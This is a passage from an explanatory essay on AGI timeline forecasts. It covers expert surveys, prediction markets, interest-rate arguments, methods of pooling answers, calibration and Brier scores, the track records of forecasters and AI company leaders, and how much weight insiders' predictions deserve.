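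The organizers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people. This is easier to meet than LEAP's definition in one respect, because it allows for a few jobs that AI can't do. But it includes physical work, and some respondents said they would have given earlier dates for computer jobs alone, by one to three years in one case. It also didn't require the AI to be on sale or anyone to agree that it was AGI. Even so, differences in definition seem unlikely to explain most of the gap between 2033 and 2057.

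Selection probably explains more of the gap between the two polls. People who think AGI is a lifetime away have less reason to make AI risk their career, so few of them become leaders in the field and get invited to such a meeting. Suppose 20% of all AI experts expect AGI around 2032 and 80% expect it around 2060. If the first group is ten times as likely to attend, it will make up 71% of attendees, and the median answer at the meeting will be about 2032, compared with about 2060 among all experts.

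Selection explains why the group's answer is early, but the answer could still be right. Some attendees may have joined the field because they had studied the evidence longer than others had. A poll can't distinguish people who became worried by studying the evidence from people who were already worried when they started. Readers of the results also objected that attendees had been given influential memos to read beforehand. The organizers thought many had answered before reading them, and the complaint was mainly about which risks deserve more money, so the memos probably had very little effect on the dates.

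### Metaculus and prediction markets

Forecasts on the website Metaculus change every day, so they stay more current than surveys. Anyone can join and enter a probability or a distribution over dates, and the site displays a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Participants earn points, not money, for accuracy.

Metaculus has long-running questions on "weak" and "strong" AGI, each with a list of tests that a single system must pass. The harder list requires the system to pass a long, adversarial Turing test, in which expert judges try to tell it from a person, and to assemble a complicated model car. According to Sarma and colleagues, forecasts on such questions had moved from about 50 years away to about five by 2025, even where the criteria include robotics. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues placed the central estimates from prediction markets in the 2030s.

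Fixed tests avoid arguments over what AGI means, but people can still dispute whether the tests are the right ones. A system could transform research and still fail because it can't build a model car. A system able to pass every test might also not count as AGI until somebody ran the full set. The forecasters are self-selected, too, and people who find the subject exciting are more likely to spend time updating their forecasts.

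On a prediction market, people trade tickets that pay $1 if an event occurs, and observers usually read a price of 40 cents as a probability of 40%. This reading is too low for distant events, because the money spent on a ticket could have earned interest elsewhere. At 4% a year, a guaranteed dollar in four years is worth only 85 cents today, so a 40-cent price for a four-year ticket implies a probability of about 47%, unless the exchange pays interest on the stake. Traders who think money will be worthless after superintelligence arrives will pay even less, for the same reason that Kokotajlo found bets on his own timeline unattractive.

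Prediction markets also need outcomes that someone can verify, so their contracts tend to be about announcements. The price of a contract on whether OpenAI will declare AGI depends partly on what the company's executives find useful to say.

### What interest rates imply

In early 2023, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that the market for long-term loans, which is much larger than any prediction market, also contains a forecast about AI. They reasoned that people save because they expect money to be useful later. People would have less reason to save if they expected AI to make everyone rich, and no reason if they expected it to kill everyone. In either case they would save less and borrow more, which would raise real interest rates (rates after inflation).

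The standard formula for the real interest rate, *r*, is *r* = *δ* + *θg*, where *δ* is people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and *θ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With *δ* at 1%, *θ* at 1 and growth at 2%, the real rate is 3%. If everyone were sure of 30% growth, it would be 31%.

Nobody is certain that AI will cause an economic boom, but even a moderate probability should noticeably raise real interest rates. Suppose savers think AI might make everyone ten times as rich within ten years, and that growth will otherwise stay at 2%. Under these assumptions, a 20% chance of the boom raises the ten-year real rate from 3% to about 5%, and a 50% chance raises it to about 9%. A 50% chance of extinction instead of a boom raises it to a little over 10%.

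When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish wrote their paper, long-term inflation-protected US government bonds paid less than 2%. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next few decades or the market was badly wrong. If the market was wrong, investors who recognized this could profit by betting that rates would rise. The bet would pay off as soon as other investors changed their minds, which could happen years before superintelligence arrived, so it avoids much of the usual objection to betting on superintelligence.

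One objection is that most investors may not have considered the arrival of superintelligence. Prices reflect the beliefs of people with a lot of money, and a few well-informed investors can't move the whole market for government debt. They might also have to wait a long time, at considerable cost, for everyone else to agree with them.

A more interesting objection is that some people would respond to short timelines by saving *more*. The formula treats everyone as a single average person who shares in the boom. A lawyer who expects AI to take her job in 2030, and the profits to go to whoever owns the data centers, has a strong reason to save now. If enough people think like her, expecting superintelligence could even lower interest rates.

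Rates also rise for many other reasons, including government deficits and heavy borrowing to build data centers, which companies can justify without expecting AI to outperform every expert. A rise in rates would therefore be ambiguous evidence. Low rates are better evidence, but they suggest only that most investors don't expect explosive growth or extinction soon. Investors could still expect AI to surpass human experts in 2029 if, like Narayanan, they think the economy will take decades to absorb it.

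### Turning many answers into one

Every group estimate depends on the method used to combine the individual answers. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040, but the mean year was 2081. The form accepted any year from 2012 to 5000, so a few very late answers pulled the mean far into the future. The calculation also left out the seven people who said they would never reach 50%, since "never" can't be averaged with a year. A median could have included them by ranking "never" after every year.

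AI Impacts averages respondents' probabilities instead of their dates. Each respondent gives three points on a timeline, such as the years for 10%, 50% and 90%, and AI Impacts fits a smooth curve through them. For HLMI, it averaged 1,714 of these curves. The average probability reaches 50% in 2047, but this is not the date given by a typical respondent. If half of the respondents gave a 95% chance of HLMI by 2040 and the other half gave 5%, the pooled median would be 2040, although no respondent would put the chance by then near 50%.

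Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, shows that both steps involve judgment calls. Three points don't determine a curve, particularly beyond the last point, and the curves AI Impacts uses always rise to 100% eventually, which excludes the possibility that the event never happens. Adamczewski prefers to report a range instead of a single year. He combines the survey's questions about tasks and occupations to get a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range is probably a less misleading summary than "2047", which comes from the same respondents, because it reflects the disagreement between the two questions.

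Researchers can pool probabilities for a single date in at least three ways. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of expert-beating AI before 2029 at 50%, 20% and 1%. The median is 20% and the mean is about 24%. Some forecasters prefer to convert each probability to odds, take the geometric mean (here, multiply the three odds and take the cube root), and convert the result back to a probability. The odds are 1, 0.25 and about 0.01, which gives 12%.

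The geometric mean gives a lot of weight to extreme confidence. If the third forecaster says 0.1% instead of 1%, the median stays at 20% and the mean hardly moves, but the geometric mean drops to about 6%. That drop is appropriate if she has a good reason for choosing a probability ten times lower, but it is a serious flaw if she only meant "very unlikely". The median or the mean seems safer for surveys like these because AI researchers have little practice with small probabilities.

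All these methods discard the spread of individual forecasts. AI Impacts plots individual timelines from 2023 behind the combined one, and they differ enormously. A panel split evenly between people who expect AGI around 2035 and people who expect it around 2065 could report a median of 2050, and a government that relied on that median would be planning for a year that neither group finds especially likely.

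### How far apart leaders and panels really are

The table sets the group estimates beside two of the individual forecasts.

| Who | When | Event | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents | 2012–2013 | AI does most professions as well as a typical person | 50% by 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 738 researchers | 2022 | AI does every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2060 |
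| AI Impacts, 2,778 researchers | October 2023 | AI does every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2,778 researchers | October 2023 | AI does every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2116 |
| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | AI could automate over 90% of 2025 roles | 50% by 2033 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Panel majority agrees AGI exists | About 40% by 2050 |
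| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Panel majority agrees AGI exists | About 40% by 2047 |
| Dario Amodei | February 2026 | "Country of geniuses in a data center" | 50% in one to three years, 90% in ten |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |

Amodei and the LEAP experts make the best comparison because they gave their forecasts within three months of each other and both had non-physical work in mind. Amodei gave his event a 90% chance by February 2036. The experts' answers don't reach 20% until 2039, so their figure for 2036 must be lower. Amodei's odds of 9 to 1 in favor are therefore at least 36 times the experts' odds, which are no better than 4 to 1 against.

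Definitions explain only a small part of this gap. Amodei's geniuses are smarter than Nobel Prize winners, a higher standard than the 90th percentile of a profession. LEAP's extra conditions push its date later. But if they account for the whole difference between 20% for agreed AGI and 35% for an impact as large as agriculture's, they change the odds by a factor of about two, leaving a factor of about 17 unexplained.

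Definitions matter much more for some other leaders. Legg's 2028 date is for minimal AGI, so a LEAP panelist could accept it and still answer 2050 to the panel's own question. Brockman says AGI is already here, but he probably disagrees with the panel mostly about what counts as AGI.

Opinion can move quickly, so the date of the poll matters when comparing it with more recent forecasts. Within weeks of METR's report on Anthropic, which appeared months after the LEAP wave closed, Lifland and colleagues all came to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. If LEAP's experts had since brought their conditional median forward by thirteen years, as far as AI researchers moved theirs between 2022 and 2023, it would now be 2037. That would still be most of a decade later than Kokotajlo's date, and the panel has shown no sign of moving that fast. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026,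 experts who answered both times raised their expected level of AI impact by only 0.2 on the ten-level scale, and superforecasters raised theirs by about 0.4.

Survey timing can't explain the rest of the difference, because the safety leaders polled in February answered before the LEAP panel and still gave a much earlier date. The difference comes mostly from whom the organizers asked. Experts do disagree about timelines, and the choice of respondents determines which side of that dispute a poll represents. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organization and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

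One LEAP question avoids the problem of definitions almost entirely. The institute asked when an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. When the survey opened, the best AI could do this for tasks of up to 1.5 hours, so eight hours was 2.4 doublings away. At METR's older pace of seven months per doubling, AI would reach eight hours in autumn 2027. At the faster pace since 2023, it would get there in spring 2027. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

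The experts also expected a horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Their median answers imply that the horizon would double in about seven months during the rest of 2026 and then take around three years to double again. Few experts may have had that path in mind, since the two medians can come from different people. But the typical panelist evidently expected the trend to slow sharply, while Amodei was betting his company's budget on the trend continuing. Someone who expects such a slowdown will give a late date for AGI under any definition.

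## Calibration and track records

Nobody can yet check a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2050. But many people who give such dates have also made short-term forecasts about AI, and some of those can now be checked. Those forecasts can be used to measure these people's accuracy and, separately, their calibration.

A forecaster is well calibrated if her probabilities match how often things happen, so that about 70% of the events she calls 70% likely happen. She is accurate if she gives high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but can't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. Someone who says 90% before most of the wet days and 5% before most of the dry ones can be just as well calibrated and is far more accurate. A confident forecast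 is one with a probability close to 0% or 100%, so Suleyman's "certainly by '28" is more confident than Clark's 60% but not necessarily better.

### Scoring a probability

Forecasting tournaments usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 60% forecast scores 0.4², or 0.16, if the event happens, and 0.6², or 0.36, if it doesn't. Someone who forecasts 50% for every event always scores 0.25.

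The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets her best expected score (lower is better) by stating the probability she believes. If she believes 60% and says so, she expects 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36, or 0.24. If she says 90% to sound decisive, she expects 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81, or 0.33. In general, if she believes *q* and says *p*, her expected score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². Her stated probability affects only the second term, which is zero when *p* = *q*.

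Without the squaring, the rule would reward exaggeration. If she honestly reported 60%, her expected score would be 0.48, and she could improve it to 0.40 by claiming to be certain. Grading predictions only as hits or misses creates a similar problem, because forecasters get no credit for expressing uncertainty.

*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives an idea of what good scores look like, reporting 0.146 for the combined forecasts of superforecasters and 0.195 for those of regular forecasters. These scores come from carefully worded questions with clear answers, and questions about AGI rarely have such clear answers.

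### Why one date is not enough

Superintelligence will arrive at most once, so its arrival can't show whether anyone is calibrated. Suppose a listener trusts Kokotajlo and Erdil equally, and counts Kokotajlo's "over 50%" as 50%. If AI that beats every expert arrives before 2029, she should put 71% of her trust in Kokotajlo, because he gave that outcome 50% and Erdil gave it 20%. If it doesn't, she should put 62% of her trust in Erdil, because he gave that outcome 80% and Kokotajlo gave it 50%. Either way, she would still be far from certain who is the better forecaster. Legg has kept nearly the same date since 2011, which still counts as only one forecast.

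Twenty forecasts are weak evidence of whether someone is well calibrated. If a well-calibrated person calls twenty unrelated events 70% likely, between 11 and 17 of them will happen about nine times in ten. If someone's "70%" events happen only 60% of the time, the count will still fall in that range about three times in four. Twenty forecasts about AI usually provide even less evidence, because they are rarely unrelated. When AI improves faster than expected, its scores in mathematics, programming and hacking tend to exceed expectations together.

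Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* has some of the best direct data on calibration. It covers 421 people, mostly early in their careers, who forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025. Some of them also gave ranges that they thought were 80% likely to contain the answer. About 87% of the ranges for SWE-Bench Verified contained the true score, but only 58% of those for AI companies' revenue contained the true figure of $30.4 billion. Across all 906 ranges, the share was 77%, close to the ideal 80%. But these ranges were tested against only seven outcomes, so the result is weaker evidence of good calibration than 906 independent tests would be.

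The group's median forecast for the best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with checkable answers, was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median was close partly by luck, since forecasts made before the announcement were mostly far too low and those made after it were somewhat too high.

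### Todd's scorecard

In October 2026, Todd reviewed eighteen months of forecasts, including his own. Many came from the LEAP panel, which he had joined in August 2025.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming) score | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
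| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel about both benchmarks, but AI still passed his end-of-2026 figures a year early. His FrontierMath forecast was also worse than the one in the Epoch survey, though he made it more than half a year later. He gives two reasons for his errors. In 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also treated benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line, when going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going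 from 10% to 20%.

The LEAP panel's forecasts for time horizons became outdated fastest. In the spring 2026 survey, the public's median forecast for the end of the year was 3 hours and the experts' was 3.4. METR announced a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, three days before the survey closed, as the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged in its report.

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders mostly overestimated it, but only slightly. Todd suggests that when leaders said something would happen in six months, listeners should have expected it in six to eighteen months. This rule is hard to extend to longer forecasts because it could mean adding up to a year or multiplying by up to three. Something Amodei expects in three years could take up to four years on the first reading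 and up to nine on the second.

The biggest surprise was in mathematics. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, far ahead of the 2054 median that AI researchers gave AI Impacts in December 2024. If the chance of success were the same each year, that median would imply only about a 4% chance of a solution so soon. Todd had given a 7% chance of one by the end of 2027. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports a more optimistic median forecast from its experts, a 60% chance by 2040, but that is still only about 6% a year, and its question required only that AI give substantial help.

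A single result that was given a 4% chance doesn't prove bad calibration, since one in 25 such events should happen. But the researchers underestimated the chance of the mathematics result, just as the panels underestimated progress on the benchmarks. Todd names only one person who predicted the result, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, whose July 2025 forecast Marcus had called "pure fantasy".

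Todd and most other forecasters, including those who underestimated AI's abilities, were right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may be too high.

### One hit in five

Other scorekeepers seem to reach the opposite conclusion. In mid-August, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed twelve well-known predictions and counted one hit and four misses among the five that had been settled. It had the same five verdicts in September. The hit was a forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. The misses were Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025,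 and Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code.

The two scorecards cover different people. The ledger's editors look for the "loudest" predictions, which are usually the most extreme, while Todd used panel questions that cautious people had also answered. Forecasts that are too early are also proved wrong sooner. Musk's 2025 date failed when 2025 ended, but the ledger's entry for LeCun, who put human-level AI a decade away, can be proved wrong only if human-level AI arrives sooner. A list like this will therefore record optimists' errors first.

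The scorecards give mostly similar results for company leaders. Three of the ledger's four misses are leaders' forecasts, and Todd also thinks leaders' forecasts were too early. But a forecast that comes true six months late is a miss in the ledger and nearly right under Todd's rule.

Hinton's case shows how much a forecaster's record depends on the grader's choice of test. He said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and that people should stop training radiologists. The ledger's test was whether AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021. He failed that test, since the number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. His advice was clearly bad, but the number of radiologists doesn't show whether AI had become better at reading scans.

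The ledger lists the Olympiad forecast as a hit for Yudkowsky, but he may have thought the event would probably not happen. In a bet with Christiano, he gave it a probability of at least 16%, against Christiano's 8%. If his probability was close to 16%, his Brier score was about 0.71, which is better than Christiano's 0.85 but much worse than the 0.25 he would have scored by saying 50%.

Five cases is also a very small sample. Even if the ledger's editors had picked them at random, one hit in five would be consistent with a long-run success rate anywhere from under 1% to 72%.

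A forecaster's success rate depends on how partial hits are counted. State of AI Report's *Predictions* covers 69 predictions from that annual review, which its own team graded as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The success rate is 48% if partial hits count as misses, 57% if they count as half, and 67% if they count in full. For the ten predictions from the 2025 edition, the same three rules give 20%, 45% and 70%.

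The choice of which forecasts to include can completely determine the success rate in a track record. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists only forecasts that have failed or are still open, so its success rate will always be zero. Some of its entries are fair, such as Marvin Minsky's 1970 claim that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years. But it also counts the mathematician I. J. Good as wrong for writing in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" in the twentieth century. That is a probability of just over 50%, and such events fail to happen nearly half the time.

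### Did AI write 90% of the code?

Amodei's forecast about code is the hardest case in the ledger. In March 2025 he said he thought that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months it might be writing essentially all of it. The Information took the first part to refer to all code everywhere. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, tried to check the more charitable reading that he meant code at Anthropic. Its estimates date from October 2025, about a month after the six months ran out, and rest partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees.

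| What "the code" means | Had AI written 90% of it? |
| --- | --- |
| All code, everywhere | No |
| Code that Anthropic's engineers merged into shared software | No, more like 50% |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that people run once | Possibly; closer to 90% than to 50% |
| Merged code on particular Anthropic teams | Yes, on a minority of teams |

That October, Amodei told an interviewer the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but when pressed he said it was true "on many teams". In February 2026 he told Patel that it had happened "at least at some places", including Anthropic. He also called it "a very weak criterion" of progress toward replacing software engineers.

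Amodei is right about that, but the ledger's rating still seems fair. He said "the code" without limiting it to a few teams at his own company. Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's merged code by May 2026, fourteen months after the forecast, so even on a charitable reading, the forecast came true late, if at all. Still, concluding from the miss that AI coding had stalled would have been a bigger mistake than Amodei's.

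An author at Redwood Research interprets Amodei's words as about a 65% chance within six months, which would earn a Brier score of 0.42, poor but not terrible. The author is more worried that Amodei hasn't plainly admitted the prediction was wrong. Forecasters who decide afterward what they meant can almost always find an interpretation that came true.

Some larger forecasts will soon raise the same difficulty. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes Anthropic's March 2025 submission to the White House, in which the company said it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic described this as AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, so graders will have to decide how many disciplines count as "most" and what matching a prize winner involves. In February 2026, Amodei's hunch was one to three years, which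 puts early 2027 at the early edge of his range. Musk's forecast should be easier to grade. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes him as saying that AI "smarter than any human at anything" would come that year or, failing that, "next year for sure", and records no further condition. He has since moved his forecast to the end of 2027 or 2028.

### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament avoids some of these problems because its organizers wrote the questions in advance and asked for probabilities. In 2022 it brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and pandemics. The organizers wanted to know whether people who disagreed about threats to humanity could persuade each other, and whether the better short-range forecasters held different views about the long run.

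By 2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had been far too cautious in their AI forecasts.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
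| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Language models improved faster than people expected, and this is probably the main reason for all four results. If it explains them entirely, the evidence favors the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. If the results were instead four independent tests of the two forecasters, the ratios of their probabilities would multiply, and the evidence would favor the experts by about 65 to 1.

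Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, but the superforecasters were less so. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters tended to expect technology to change slowly, which made their forecasts more accurate on climate technology but less accurate on AI.

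Individual participants also failed to beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and one extending the current trend. The organizers explain that many of the questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly. The median of all participants' forecasts was much better than a typical individual's forecast, but it didn't clearly beat the trend formula.

Forecasters also underestimated AI progress in earlier contests. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes one that the statistician Jacob Steinhardt started in 2021, in which professional forecasters expected much less progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks than occurred. They underestimated progress again the following year, and AI experts did even worse than the forecasters.

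People seem to have consistently underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests since 2021, but they have not underestimated every kind of AI progress. An analysis of a Metaculus tournament, published by Open Philanthropy, found that forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 32 milestones in AI Impacts' 2016 survey and judged that researchers had, on the whole, got the pace "just right".

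### How closely events have followed *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their coauthors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It is a more demanding case because it contains many predictions with specific dates, which could turn out wrong. In the scenario, AI companies automate coding early in 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of that year.

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July, after more data came in. In August, Lifland and colleagues put it at 70% to 90%.

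Some predictions were much more accurate than others. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario predicted that AI's score on SWE-Bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. It also predicted that the leading company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication, but OpenAI didn't reach that valuation until October. According to Todd, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year by September 2026, while the scenario predicted $38 billion for the largest AI company.

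The overall pace also depends on how the authors combine these results. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66% in February, while treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Time horizons were at 104% of the pace in the authors' central model but 66% of the pace on an erroneous graph they had published. The authors also grade their own predictions, and some grades depend on their own estimates, such as how much AI was speeding up programmers at the start of 2025.

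Still, the pace gives a rough date for superintelligence, which the scenario reaches 33 months after publication. At 90% of the scenario's pace, that would take about 37 months, until spring 2028, and at 70%, 47 months, until early 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected the later stages to take longer than this calculation suggests, because computing power and the number of researchers can't keep growing as fast.

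Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. It deserves credit for that, especially since its authors meant it as their single most likely path and their median dates were later. But it set the events that made it famous, the automation of research and the leap to superintelligence, in 2027, and its good record so far comes from the more ordinary years before that.

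### From benchmarks to superintelligence

These records matter most because many timelines depend on the trends they test. The LEAP experts expected METR's 80% horizon to reach eight hours in 2030. When it passed three hours in May, an expert could have concluded that she was right about the pace but had started too low, which would make her eight-hour date about half a year earlier. But if the horizon reaches Todd's figure of six hours by the end of 2026, it will have doubled in about eight months, and at that rate it will pass eight hours in spring 2027. She would then have been wrong about the pace as well, and any AGI date that relied on a slowdown should move earlier by much more than half a year.

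Mathematics provides more direct evidence. AI went from solving FrontierMath problems to having real insights within about a year, though Todd himself had expected a larger gap between the two. This weakens the earlier objection that benchmarks have known answers while research requires new ideas, at least for subjects where a computer can check the result.

People who forecast benchmarks equally well can still disagree about when AI will overtake humans. In Epoch AI's survey, those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate on benchmarks as those who expected it later. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference could easily have been chance. Epoch AI gives the example of Erdil, who expects a late date because he thinks high benchmark scores mean less than others suppose, not because he expects scores to rise slowly.

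In the persuasion tournament, too, participants' accuracy on short-range forecasts had almost no correlation with how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. This is weaker evidence about timelines, since someone can expect superintelligence soon without expecting a catastrophe.

Skill at short-range questions may also not carry over to long-range ones. The blogger niplav studied forecasts on Metaculus and PredictionBook and found that they were generally less accurate when people made them longer before the outcome. AI forecasting systems raise a similar question. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that they equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how their performance declines on less traditional ones.

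The record is a good reason to discount a late date from someone who expected benchmark progress to have slowed by now. It is much weaker evidence for Kokotajlo's timeline over Erdil's, because they disagree mainly about what happens once AI does the research. A question from the persuasion tournament will be a more direct test in 2030, when the organizers check whether Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and the experts gave it 9%.

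## How much weight an insider's number deserves

Track records can't yet show whether Kokotajlo or Erdil is right about superintelligence, so a listener also has to consider what each speaker could know and why they might say what they do. Most people who hear Amodei or Altman give a date can't see their companies' unreleased models or check their reasoning. For these listeners the forecast is testimony, and they have to decide how much the speaker's belief should influence their own.

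Testimony is strong evidence if the speaker would be much more likely to give it when it is true than when it is false. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will beat every human expert before 2029, and then hears the head of an AI company say that it will. She thinks insiders would say this 90% of the time if it is true and 30% of the time if it is false. In 100 such situations, the claim would be true in 20, and an insider would make it in 18 of those. It would be false in the other 80, and an insider would make it in 24 of those. Insiders would therefore make the claim 42 times and be right 18 times, so she should raise her estimate from 20% to about 43%.

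Now suppose the insider's company is about to sell shares, and she thinks commercial interest would lead him to make the claim 60% of the time even if it were false. He would then be right in 18 cases out of 66, and her estimate should move only to 27%. The same discount can apply even if he is sincere, because a man whose career depends on the claim may be just as likely to believe it when it is false.

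How much she should change her estimate depends on the ratio between the two percentages, which is 3 in the first case and 1.5 in the second. The speaker in the second case would be more informative if he said that such AI is a long way off. He would fail to make the original claim 10% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false, so her estimate should drop from 20% to about 6%.

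### What insiders can see

The main reason to defer to insiders is that they work with models the public hasn't seen. This mattered in November. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic's progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and had otherwise kept its old pace. That argument became much harder to make once METR added the company's unreleased models. Mowshowitz also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says AI companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users. If so, insiders also know more about what the public models can do.

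But insiders' private information covers only part of the question. The blogger Karthik Tadepalli argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that METR's evidence is about how far AI can automate AI research. Many people with long timelines accept that AI may soon automate this research. They doubt the next step, from a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to AI that beats experts in every field, because they think AI will need data from those fields that is slow to collect. Working at an AI company gives a person little special knowledge about this step.

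Insiders can also misjudge their own experience. Anthropic's staff gave their estimate of a 12-fold speed-up by clicking emoji in informal Slack polls. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, than give up its best models. He suspects that the researchers would reject both statements. When OpenAI asked its researchers directly about such trades, the median researcher was willing to give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to use the latest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. By the same calculation, that implies a speed-up of about 1.3-fold.

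This comparison exaggerates the gap, because OpenAI's researchers were valuing the latest AI against an older model that was already useful, while Anthropic's staff were probably comparing AI with working without it. But that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference between 1.3 and 12. People who have to say what they would give up for a tool probably think harder about their answer than people who click on an emoji.

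Clark's 60% depends less on testimony, because he drew primarily on published papers and released products. A listener who has studied the same benchmarks has already taken most of his evidence into account. If she raises her estimate again because a co-founder of Anthropic finds those benchmarks convincing, she is partly counting them twice. He may still interpret them better than she does, and he probably wouldn't have published 60% if Anthropic's private results had clearly pointed the other way. She can also check the evidence he lists, so his motives matter less than those of a leader who gives only a date.

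### Believers and their colleagues

Selection bias is a more serious reason than dishonesty to doubt an insider's forecast. Legg and Amodei expected powerful AI before they had impressive models to show, and people who think AGI is a century away rarely found companies to build it. Suppose 95% of AI founders would announce short timelines if superintelligence were close, and 90% would if it weren't. A listener who thought there was a 20% chance that it was close should then move only to 21% after hearing one founder's short timeline, even if the founder is honest.

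In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the forecasts of AGI conference-goers and the most-cited AI authors were ten years apart, which gives some idea of how large this effect can be even with far less money at stake.

One reply is that selection also favors good judgment. Amodei and Legg bet on growing computing power when many researchers doubted it would be enough, and they have been largely right so far, which is a reason to take their arguments seriously. But listeners already knew what the two men believed, so hearing it again adds little. An insider's change of mind, such as Hassabis's in October, is more informative.

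Colleagues also influence one another. In the written debate *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, one participant admits to being strongly influenced by "whoever I have talked with most recently". The participant's median for superintelligence is decades away after talking with some researchers, which they contrast with talking to Kokotajlo.

It is often sensible to move an estimate toward a well-informed colleague's, but when two people do this to each other, the result can mislead outsiders. Suppose one researcher goes from 30% to 45% because her colleague seems confident, and he then goes from 50% to 60% because she now agrees with him. Neither has learned anything new about AI since they started talking, but an outsider who polled them would see two estimates that seemed to support each other.

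### The revisions of November 2026

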